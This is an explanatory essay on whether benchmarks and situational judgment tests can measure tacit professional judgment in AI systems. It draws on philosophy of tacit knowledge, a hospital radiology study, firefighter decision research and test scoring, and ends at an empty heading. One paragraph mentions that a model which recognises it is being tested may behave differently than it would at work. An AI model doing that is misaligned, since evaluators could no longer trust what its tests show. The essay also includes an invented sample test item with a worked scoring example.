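# Measuring tacit situational judgment in AI systems used in high-stakes professions

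## What is tacit situational judgment, and why might benchmarks miss it?

Situational judgment is the ability to recognize which features of a case matter and to choose an action that fits them. Experienced doctors, pilots and military commanders often exercise it using what philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge, which guides their actions but which they cannot fully put into words. Psychologists and professional schools have tried for decades to measure this judgment in people. AI systems are now entering the same professions, and evaluators usually test them with benchmarks of exam-style questions that have fixed answers. It is unclear whether these benchmarks measure situational judgment at all.

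A case from laser physics shows how a textbook answer can fail on a detail. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to build a new device, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) recounts that many builders worked from a circuit diagram in which a lead joined a capacitor to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so they stood it on the bench. The laser then did not work because the lead was too long, and in a circuit that fires high voltage in pulses, a long lead has too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current). Groups with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. A newcomer could succeed by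 copying that arrangement without understanding inductance. The diagram was correct, but it showed only which parts to connect, not how close together they needed to be.

### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins on knowledge without words

The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to ride but cannot say how he keeps his balance. Polanyi's later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, contains the widely quoted line "we can know more than we can tell" and opens with the example of recognizing a face. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that example. We can pick out a familiar face among a million and usually cannot say how, yet a witness at a police station can put together a likeness from a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. The witness does this by matching each drawing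 against a remembered whole that he could not have described. This suggests that a test with a well-chosen task can draw out knowledge that a direct question cannot. Polanyi also described a pianist who falters when he pays attention to his own fingers, so asking people to explain a skill may even spoil their performance.

Gilbert Ryle made a related point with a different argument. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do things well, and rejected the view that intelligent action always requires consulting facts or rules first. His main argument is a regress, which Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, explains with assembly instructions. To follow them, I must know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skilled act needed instructions, applying those instructions would also be a skilled act and would need further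 instructions, without end. Some skills must therefore work without instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* reports that Ryle summarized his view as knowing-how being logically prior to knowing-that. A doctor who knows every guideline must still recognize which one applies to a patient, and another guideline can only partly replace that skill. Ryle's argument requires only that the doctor can exercise the skill without consulting a description of it. This is a weaker claim than Polanyi's, because it leaves open whether the skill can be described.

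In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divides what Polanyi's term covers into three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of that book, gives the examples of someone keeping a secret and someone who does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a group and sharing its sense of what is acceptable. Collins says a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far the finished product may vary and still be acceptable. People could in principle put the relational and somatic kinds into words or formulas, but they cannot do this with the collective kind, "as far as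 we can foresee".

Relational knowledge is the easiest kind of tacit knowledge for a model trained on text to acquire, because it enters the training data once somebody writes it down, as physicists eventually did with the inductance of the laser's leads. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) adds that professionals now supply this knowledge in their ordinary work, by labelling images or correcting a model's drafts, while somatic knowledge remains largely inaccessible to models. A text-only model may be able to recite the physics of balance, but it has no body to keep upright. Lacking a body is a serious limitation for performing surgery, but less so for deciding whether to operate. Whether a model can acquire collective knowledge from text is disputed.

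The three labels do not sort professions neatly, though. Ganuthula and Balaraman classify a clinician's diagnostic hunch as relational knowledge. Collins had already objected when a reviewer classified a master craftsman's skill the same way, arguing that the three kinds usually occur together. A hunch about a sick child probably combines things a colleague could have mentioned, the feel of an abdomen, and a shared sense of how much risk is acceptable on the ward.

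### Can a machine have such knowledge?

One side of the dispute holds that AI cannot learn from text what nobody has written down. The Brookings Institution's commentary *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* states that someone must extract tacit knowledge and put it into words before AI can learn it. As indirect evidence, it cites a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, in which measured features of design and context explained about 30% of the variation in results. The commentary attributes a large part of the rest to practitioners' unrecorded skill. This is weak evidence, because the unexplained variation could have other causes, including measurement error and missing variables, which the commentary itself raises.

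Collins and Thorne have a better argument, because they can say where the missing knowledge is. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The paper looked professional and its author was a university physics professor, but the physicists chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, "tacit aspects of style", and the feeling that this was a typical anti-relativity paper of an outdated kind. Physicists learn such criteria by talking to one another in small, closed groups, and models don't take part in those conversations. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources alone, since fringe journals leave statistical traces. They also concede that a model that handles speech could in future join an expert group and listen,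 though they think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first.

Learning systems can pick up patterns that nobody has stated as rules. Ganuthula and Balaraman recount that the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s often missed the tacit side of expertise because professionals struggled to put it into words. A system that learns from examples does not need them to. Game-playing programs are the clearest example. Chuma and colleagues describe a line of systems, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo, in which a trained network proposes moves or proof steps and an exact check (the rules of the game, or a proof checker) determines whether they succeeded. The strongest of these systems discard bad options using valuations that no one can state, so the tacit part of the skill has arguably moved into the network's weights. However, decisions on a hospital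 ward often lack the definite result that every game of Go provides.

An experiment on mathematics tutoring comes closer to professional work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and had it infer a written guide to how the experts think. They compared this with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o's replies scored about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale when it used the inferred guide than when it used the interview guide. Human novices who studied the inferred guide also ended up about half a point closer to the experts' scores. The inferred guide therefore captured something in the experts' behaviour that the interviews had not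 brought out, but this was mostly tone. The replies clearly improved in how caring they sounded, while the gains in usefulness were too small to separate from chance. GPT-4o also did the main scoring. Because the model put the pattern into words, the pattern was expressible all along, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms. The experiment therefore does not address the harder kinds.

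Some of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. His definition requires, roughly, that a single internal structure be the common cause of a whole family of related outputs. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this condition, but Budding argues that the architecture of current models allows it and points to preliminary evidence that some models do. However, Budding is concerned with knowledge of meanings and facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, which is very different from a physician's sense that something is wrong. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge cannot be written down at any length. If so, no rulebook could capture it,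 but a system that learns from examples might still acquire it.

Go and, to a lesser extent, the tutoring experiment suggest that machines can learn some things nobody has stated. But a model can learn a pattern only if the pattern leaves some trace in the data, and much professional talk leaves none. How much this limits models in a given profession needs to be tested.

### A definition that evaluators can test

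For measurement, tacit situational judgment has three parts. The person or system notices cues, which are features of the situation that bear on what is going on or what to do. It chooses an action that fits them. It also recognizes when a case is beyond its competence, and stops, asks or hands over. A good laser builder would have noticed the length of the lead, moved the capacitor and, if unable to do either, visited a laboratory with a working laser.

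On the last of these, Collins and Thorne draw on their earlier work to claim that language models, unlike people, do not assess their own expertise before they assert something. Evaluators can check this claim.

None of the three parts requires the knowledge behind the behaviour to be tacit, because a test shows what a candidate does and rarely whether the candidate could have explained it. But tacit knowledge can make the test harder to write. The experts who should supply the right answers may be unable to say which cues they used, particularly if they recognised a workable action at once without comparing options, as research on recognition-primed decisions describes.

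AI researchers use the similar phrase "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge that it is an AI system and, in particular, that someone is testing it. A model could have this knowledge and still fail to notice that a patient is deteriorating, or the reverse. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would at work, which would distort a test of judgment as it would any other test.

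### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by several properties, and three of them recur whenever someone proposes to measure judgment.

Reliability is how consistent a score would be if the test were repeated with other cases or raters. Radiologists estimate the maturity of a child's skeleton by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) note in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* that different radiologists give different readings, and that the same radiologist may give a different reading on another occasion. A score based on a single reading therefore depends partly on chance.

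Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose an exam is meant to show whether doctors prescribe safely, and every question about pregnancy states that the patient is pregnant. Candidates only need to recall which drugs to avoid, whereas a doctor in the clinic also has to think to ask whether the patient is pregnant. The exam might be highly reliable, ranking the same candidates in the same order every year, while measuring their recall but not whether they would think to ask.

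Predictive validity is how well scores predict later performance in real work. A medical school would have evidence of it if its top scorers made fewer diagnostic errors three years later. It is the property that matters most to anyone about to hand over decisions, and it takes the longest to establish because someone has to wait for the outcomes and record them.

### Five tools in an American hospital

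Lebovitz and colleagues studied how high-scoring AI tools fared in daily practice. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 physician managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital as they assessed five image-reading AI tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. All five tools had strong published results, mostly reported as AUC, which measures how well a tool separates positive from negative cases (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

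| Tool | Reported score | Standard behind the score | After the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Moved towards use |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Moved towards use |
| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions (a related overlap measure) | Experts' outlines, with a neuroradiologist's revisions | Moved towards use |
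| Mammogram reading | 0.93, above radiologists by 0.11 | Biopsy within 120 days | Future unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, above experts by about 0.05 | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Future unclear |

The managers then piloted the five tools on the hospital's own cases, mostly scoring the tools against labels from their own specialists. All five were disappointing, and one manager said of the tumour tool, "The segmentation is atrocious!" It had included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

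The managers looked for the reason in their own practice. The ultrasound tool judged from two cropped images without using clinical facts about the patient. In the study behind the mammogram tool, the readers worked without the patient's earlier images so that they and the software would have the same input. Radiologists regard skipping those images as malpractice, and one manager called the comparison "not even close to real practice". The managers wanted to know about diagnosis, but the published scores measured the reading of a single image.

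Then the managers began to doubt the standard itself. When they projected one of their own tumour outlines on the screen, they disagreed about whether it was any good. "I have no idea how good we are", said the manager responsible for the bone-age tool. If the hospital's labels were that unreliable, some of the disappointing results may have come from the labels rather than the tools. Lebovitz and colleagues report the managers' reactions but give no pilot scores to compare with the published ones. Weak labels can't explain all the disappointing results, though, because the two breast tools fared worst, and their published scores were based largely on biopsy and follow-up. The study covers one hospital and narrow image classifiers from 2019, so it is no guide to how today's models would perform. But it does show how a tool can score highly while lacking inputs that any practitioner would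 have asked for.

Three tools still went forward. The managers thought their existing method for tumours was so poor that almost anything would be better. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, and a case wrongly marked urgent caused them little trouble.

### What language-model benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for language models are often further from real work than those for image classifiers, which at least use real images. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used tasks invented at least partly for the benchmark. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half of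 the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers usually cannot tell whether one model would still outperform another on new questions. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Comparing these figures with the three parts of the definition suggests where benchmarks would miss judgment. The writer of an exam question has usually done the noticing already by choosing which facts to include, as with the pregnant patient. About 40% of the benchmarks used multiple choice at least in part, which also supplies the list of possible actions. And 81% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, which suits arithmetic but works badly where two good doctors would act differently. Exact matching also gives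 no credit to a candidate who rightly declines to decide, unless the stored answers include "refer this patient". Bean and colleagues did not study professional judgment in particular, and their sample ends in 2024, before some of the newer tests that use real professional work and grade it by rubric.

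## How do experienced professionals judge a situation, and when are they right?

Psychologists who began interviewing American fire officers in 1985 found that experienced people at work often decide without comparing options, whereas a multiple-choice question requires candidates to compare them. The interviews helped start the field of naturalistic decision-making, which studies how experienced people make decisions at work under time pressure and uncertainty. This research matters for testing because the answer key for a test of judgment usually comes from experts like those officers.

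### Decisions at fires

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in firefighting about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers expected officers in a hurry to compare only two options. The first fire chief told Gary Klein, the psychologist leading the work, that the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions. This story comes from *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's training company, ShadowBox.

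The researchers found 156 decision points in the officers' accounts, meaning moments when the commander could have acted differently. Commanders recognised a familiar type of situation at 127 of them (81%) and knew from experience what to do. They compared options side by side at 18 (12%), usually on a single consideration such as safety. Eight of those 18 comparisons came from one oil pumping station fire, which burned for a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Commanders had to devise something new at the remaining 11 decision points. By their own estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

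The 81% figure depends partly on what the researchers counted as a decision. Commanders could seldom name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. A stricter definition of a decision would have excluded many of the cases classed as recognition. Still, the interviewers had looked for deliberation first, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they could not find it and the commanders kept insisting that they had not compared options.

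Calderwood, Crandall and Klein later compared 12 experienced commanders with 12 relatively inexperienced ones. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports that the novices deliberated more over options and relied less on recognition. When commanders in that comparison deliberated, they thought more about what was happening than about what to do. This suggests that much of an expert's skill lies in reading the situation, which a test that scores only the choice of action would miss.

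### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's group summarised these findings in the recognition-primed decision model. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes three versions. In the simplest, the expert recognises the situation and acts at once. In the second, the expert first imagines carrying out the action to check that it will work. In the most complex, the expert rejects or modifies one action after another until one seems good enough.

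Recognition means seeing the situation as an instance of a type. Commanders had attended so many fires that separate memories had merged, and the researchers found only three cases in which one recalled a particular earlier event. Recognising the type gives the expert four things:

- the cues to watch
- an expectation of what will happen next
- the goals that are achievable
- a typical action

One commander found flames climbing a laundry chute from the basement of an apartment building. He thought the fire could be contained. Crews attack fires in vertical shafts from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. Then he saw smoke under the eaves at the front of the building. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth-floor ceiling and spreading along the hall. Putting it out was no longer his main goal, and he called a second alarm so that new crews could search for residents. The front staircase,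 which had hardly mattered before, now had to stay clear.

Experts also use their expectations to notice when they have misread a situation. In another incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was growing intensely hot and very quiet, and he had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to a combination of signs that don't normally occur together: intense heat, little noise and a fire that water barely affected. He withdrew because he could tell he had misread the fire, even though he hadn't worked out where it was.

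The next step is mental simulation. A rescue commander reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside and noticed that the roof supports had been severed. The standard procedure was to prise the metal apart with a hydraulic tool. He wondered whether the crew could push the roof off instead, and imagined the rescue at least twice, including the angle at which they would lift the driver and how they would support his back. The plan seemed to work each time, so he ordered the crew to carry it out.

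If the simulation shows a problem, the expert changes the plan or moves on to another. A commander at a highway overpass had to secure a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal supports of a sign. He considered the usual harness, but it fastened from the front, and turning her over would have been dangerous. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a new way to use it that was simple enough for his crew. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind. He went through four ideas in under a minute without comparing any two of them.

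The ladder belt was a poor choice, though. It was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. A rope tied to her wrists would have been better, but the commander thought of it only afterwards. The researchers studied how commanders decide and did not measure how often they were right. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulation training in medicine, warns against reading the model as a rule that good decisions should be fast and intuitive. It gives the example of a breathing tube placed in the gullet by mistake, where a clinician who holds to a first impression can harm the patient.

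### Interviewing for cues

The fireground interviews developed into the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through a hard incident to find the cues and options the expert considered. Klein and MacGregor recommend a non-routine case, preferably from the last few months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. The expert first tells the story from beginning to end with few interruptions. The two then build a timeline and often a map. The interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks what the expert noticed and expected each time their understanding changed. At each decision point, the interviewer asks about other possible actions, missing information and the mistakes a novice would probably make. The fireground interviewers avoided simply asking why a commander had acted, because that invites people to speculate about their motives.

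Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. When asked about particular babies, they described signs and patterns, some of them missing from the medical and nursing literature of the time. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training programme on the early signs of sepsis.

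A second neonatal study, Militello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), examined a bowel infection that killed 20–40% of the babies who developed it. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced nurses from three hospitals. Textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The early signs, such as a slightly larger belly, are common in babies who turn out to be well, so the nurses looked for combinations. One or two early digestive signs made them watchful. If signs of general infection also appeared, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the charge nurse. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant the baby needed immediate attention.

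These interviews show that experts who cannot explain a skill in general can sometimes describe the cues in a particular case. Much of the nurses' knowledge was therefore relational in Collins's sense, since they could put it into words once someone asked the right questions. But some cues are hard to describe even after an expert has named them. Militello's list of signs includes the "look of the baby", from which a new nurse would learn very little. One fire commander walked onto a factory roof, found it spongy and ordered his crew off. Klein and colleagues remark that nobody can describe that feeling, and that firefighters learn it by walking on both solid and spongy roofs. A written test that uses the word "spongy" cannot check whether the candidate would have recognised the feeling.

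### From an interview to a test item

In 2008, Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a way to turn expert judgment into exercises, later known as ShadowBox. Klein and Borders (2016) describe the method in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. Designers take a critical incident from interviews and write it up as a scenario that pauses at several decision points. At each pause, the trainee ranks a set of options, typically three to six, and writes down the reasons. The options may be actions, goals to prioritize, cues to monitor or information to seek. The trainee then sees how a small panel of experts had already ranked the same options and why, and notes what the experts considered that he or she had missed. If the experts still disagree after discussion, the trainee also sees the minority view.

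The house with the basement fire would make a good test item. The scenario could stop after the water has failed to put out the fire and ask the candidate to rank three actions: keep spraying, look for another source of the fire, or get the crew out. The description would be hard to write, because mentioning that the house has become strangely quiet does the hardest part of the noticing for the candidate, while leaving it out gives the candidate no chance to notice it. Klein and Borders suggest that video can carry subtler cues than text.

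Hintze tested his exercises on 29 newly promoted fire officers, comparing their answers with those of a panel of 14 officers who had at least 15 years' service. All the trainees worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 saw the panel's answers. On the last scenario, that group scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, against 73.6 for the others. Hintze did not adjust for starting scores, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand. Klein and Borders later tried the method on encounters between troops and civilians. After three hours of paper exercises, Marines' rankings were 28% closer to the experts' than a control group's were. An hour of exercises on a tablet produced a 21% gain among soldiers.

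In all three trials the trainees learned to answer more like the panel. The trials did not follow them into real work, so they did not test predictive validity, which here means whether the trainees then handled fires or civilians better. Medical educators have tended to drop the scoring. In the Scottish courses that Tallentire and colleagues describe, small groups of doctors watch video clips of an experienced colleague and discuss each step. Teachers found it useful that trainees could openly disagree with the expert. An evaluator who turns the rankings into a score is treating the panel as correct, so the panel needs better credentials than it would for a discussion.

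### The trouble with memory

Most of this research relies on what people remember, which is its main weakness. Of the 32 incidents in the fireground study, 11 had happened more than three years before the interview. People who know how an emergency ended may remember their reasoning as clearer than it was. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people sometimes give wrong accounts of what influenced them, even straight after the event. Klein and colleagues replied that commanders describing what they saw and heard at a real fire are in a different position from laboratory subjects guessing at their motives. They conceded that recall might still be inaccurate and presented their data as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. They also had to infer many of the answers and did not formally check that two coders would classify a decision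 the same way.

Taynor and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting data while a large wildfire was still burning. Observers at the command posts studied 17 commanders and 110 decision points. Recognition was again the most common way of deciding, which is some reassurance that this result isn't just a product of old memories. But commanders mostly compared options when making decisions about organisation and negotiation, which were 28% of the total, so recognition seems to describe how they handle the fire better than how they manage people.

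Even with better recall, interviews would not show how often experts are right, because that also depends on cases nobody mentions. Militello first asked each nurse for an occasion when her suspicion had proved correct, then for false alarms and missed cases, which many interviewers don't ask about. But a few remembered cases of each kind do not give an error rate. Measuring one would require someone to record every suspicion on the ward and compare it with what happened to the baby.

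### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he remained confident in his judgment. He later worked for several years with Klein, who had spent his own career studying the successes of intuition, to find out where they disagreed, and they were surprised to find that they agreed on most points.

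Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must have stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The links can be probabilistic. A good poker player loses many hands, but skill still improves the odds. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was probably infecting them.

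Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met, because a hunch based on long experience can feel the same as one based on a misleading resemblance. Kahneman and Klein also stress that expertise is usually patchy. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed professions where experience brings skill, such as test pilots and livestock judges, and others where it mostly does not, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses and physicians were on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, so the conditions have to be checked for each task.

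Both conditions hold reasonably well for neonatal nurses watching for infection. A baby who is becoming ill shows early signs, and blood tests or obvious symptoms soon reveal whether the nurse was right. Militello was surprised to find few differences between her experienced and less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the task. But the less experienced group had only five nurses, so she could easily have missed a real difference.

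Fire commanders also have good cues, because burning buildings follow physical laws, but it is less certain that they get enough chance to learn them. Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, reports that the most experienced commander in Warsaw had spent only 1,256 hours in command, with feedback of middling quality. Krasuski, who wants computers to take over part of the job, says that skilled intuition takes tens of thousands of hours, but this overstates the requirement. Kahneman and Klein estimate 10,000 hours for chess masters and add that most skills take less. Commanders also learn from fires they have imagined or discussed with colleagues. Still, the 1,256-hour figure does suggest that they have little practice with rare fires. At the oil pumping station, experienced chiefs spent two days unsure what to do, and one said their heads "were like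 stone". Consultants who had dealt with fires of that size saw at once what was needed.

People who pick individual shares get plenty of feedback but have almost no reliable cues to learn from. If public information could predict a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will prosper and still have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. When cues are this weak, statistical formulas tend to predict better than people, though still not very well.

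### Whose judgment can be the answer key?

An expert's judgment can reasonably serve as an answer key if the task has regular cues and the expert has had good feedback on that same task. For example, nurses who have often found out whether their suspicions of early infection were right could supply a key for recognizing it. A panel of stock-pickers could not do the same for next year's share prices, no matter how eminent its members were or how closely they agreed.

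Test designers rarely choose panels based on the members' record of results. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in naturalistic decision-making mostly rely on colleagues' opinions. Hintze required 15 years' service, and Militello took nurses who had at least five years in intensive care and whose managers had nominated them. Colleagues see things that a record of results would miss, such as how far a fire spread before the crew controlled it. But Klein and MacGregor caution that rank and years of experience do not always match performance, and that the best people may be too busy to take part or uncomfortable with long interviews.

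A record of past judgments and outcomes would be better evidence, where one exists. It can correct the panel on the question of what is going on. If tests later showed that the baby was infected, the key should record that, whatever the experts thought. The record helps less with the question of what to do, because nobody sees how the other plan would have turned out. The key for that question has to rest on agreement among qualified people, and how to score an answer when they disagree is a separate problem. Experts are also qualified only within the range of their experience. The chiefs at the pumping station could have written a sound key for a house fire, but the consultants would have had to write the one for burning oil tanks.

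## Can a written situational judgment test measure judgment, in people or in AI?

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes a situation at work and asks the candidate to choose, rate or rank several responses. Employers use SJTs to select staff because they cost much less than simulators or role-play. A language model can take one without adaptation, so they are also an obvious way to test judgment in AI. Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, date the format to the 1920s and its revival to 1990, when Stephan Motowidlo and two colleagues published a paper test meant to supplement a job interview. The three had not designed it to measure any particular psychological quality and hoped that someone might eventually discover what it did measure, which psychologists still debate.

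### A sample item and how to score it

The following item is a made-up example.

> You are the only doctor on a surgical ward at night, halfway through admitting a stable new patient. A nurse with twenty years' experience phones about a man who had bowel surgery two days ago. His pulse, blood pressure and temperature are normal, but she says he "isn't right". How appropriate is each response, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate)?
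>
> A. Ask the nurse to repeat the measurements in an hour and ring back if they change.
>
> B. Leave the admission and examine the man now.
>
> C. Phone the senior surgeon at home before seeing the man.
>
> D. Finish the admission, then examine the man.

The doctor has to decide how much weight to give an experienced nurse's unease when the measurements are normal. An SJT can also credit escalation by listing a call for help among the responses, as this one does, but this reminds the candidate that the option exists.

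This item asks what the doctor should do, but its designers could have asked "What would you do?" The answers might differ, because a tired doctor may know that the man needs a visit and still finish the admission first. In a 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, Michael McDaniel and colleagues found that "should" instructions make an SJT more like a knowledge test. "Would" instructions are meant to bring out typical behaviour, but job applicants have good reason to answer the "would" question as if it were the "should" question.

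Suppose a panel of senior doctors rates the four responses, and their average ratings become the answer key. Two candidates, Anna and Ben, rate the same responses. A simple score is the total distance between a candidate's ratings and the key, so lower is better.

| Response | Panel's average | Anna | Anna's distance | Ben | Ben's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repeat measurements in an hour | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.2 |
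| B. Examine the man now | 4.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C. Phone the surgeon first | 2.6 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D. Finish the admission first | 2.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | | 5.8 |

Anna agrees closely with the panel, except that she is too ready to wake the surgeon. Ben thinks waiting an hour is as good as going at once.

With this scoring method, a candidate who gives every response a 3 without reading the item gets a total distance of 3.6, which is much better than Ben's. Lievens and Motowidlo describe another method, which correlates the candidate's ratings with the panel's. On this item, Anna would get 0.89 and Ben 0.21. The candidate who always answers 3 would get no score, because a correlation can't be calculated when the ratings never vary. But someone who rates every response exactly one point higher than the panel did would get a perfect score.

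Both methods also hide disagreement within the panel. An average of 2.6 for phoning the surgeon could mean that all the doctors had mild doubts, or that half approved and half strongly disapproved. Script concordance tests, a format from medical education, give partial credit for answers that only a minority of the panel chose.

### Tacit-knowledge inventories and practical intelligence

In 1985 the psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg published more ambitious research using a similar kind of test. They were studying practical intelligence, which helps people handle everyday problems and which conventional intelligence tests supposedly miss. Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), in *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*, define it as the ability to find a good fit with one's surroundings by adapting to them, changing them or moving elsewhere. They point out that academic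 problems are usually well defined, with all the necessary information and one correct answer, whereas practical problems are often vague, lack information and may have several defensible solutions.

The tests are called tacit-knowledge inventories. Test writers start from incidents that taught someone a lesson no school or manual had covered. Hedlund and colleagues give the example of a US Army company commander with a micromanaging superior. The commander took only two problems to his superior, one of them a gang among the soldiers, and dealt with everything else himself. Another company commander, who kept bringing routine matters to the same man, lost his command after 12 months. A test writer could turn this story into an item by describing the superior and listing several ways of dealing with him. The score again measures how closely the candidate's ratings agree with a standard, which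 usually comes from experts.

Lessons like the company commander's are relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms, since he had no trouble putting his into words.

Hedlund and colleagues argue that the inventories measure something other than general intelligence, or *g*, the common factor behind performance on many mental tests. Scores had no significant correlation with verbal reasoning among undergraduates, business managers or salespeople. Among military leaders the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.25. Yet people with higher scores tended to have higher salaries, larger sales or better performance ratings. In one group of business executives, inventory scores explained 32% of the variation in performance on a management simulation beyond what an IQ test explained. The equivalent figure for leadership effectiveness in the army was only 4–6%. In two studies, people with longer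 service in their jobs scored lower, though people at higher levels of the organisation scored higher.

Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, rejected Sternberg and colleagues' claim, in a 2000 book, that a general factor of practical intelligence exists, is distinct from *g*, and predicts success at least as well. She objected that they had ignored considerable evidence against their theory and reported their own results selectively. The research on tacit knowledge consisted of a few studies, most of them poorly documented, in five occupations. She argued that such studies, whatever they found, could not overturn *g*'s status as the only highly general mental ability. *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence*, Sternberg's reply in the same issue of *Intelligence*, defended the research as support for his wider theory, which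 includes creative as well as practical intelligence. Gottfredson then published a response.

The executives and army officers who took these tests had already come through years of academic selection. If everyone in a sample is fairly bright, the correlation with *g* will look small even where it is substantial in the whole population, so low correlations in these groups are weak evidence of a separate ability. A study of Air Force recruits, which also found correlations near zero, is slightly stronger evidence, but the recruits took an inventory written for managers and most had probably never managed anyone.

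McDaniel and Deborah Whetzel argued in 2005 that the inventories are SJTs under another name. Hedlund and colleagues had already come close to conceding this, describing the two formats as similar and counting an SJT for federal investigators among their own supporting evidence. If the formats are the same, the much larger body of research on SJTs also applies to the inventories, and its results are more modest.

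### How well SJTs predict performance at work

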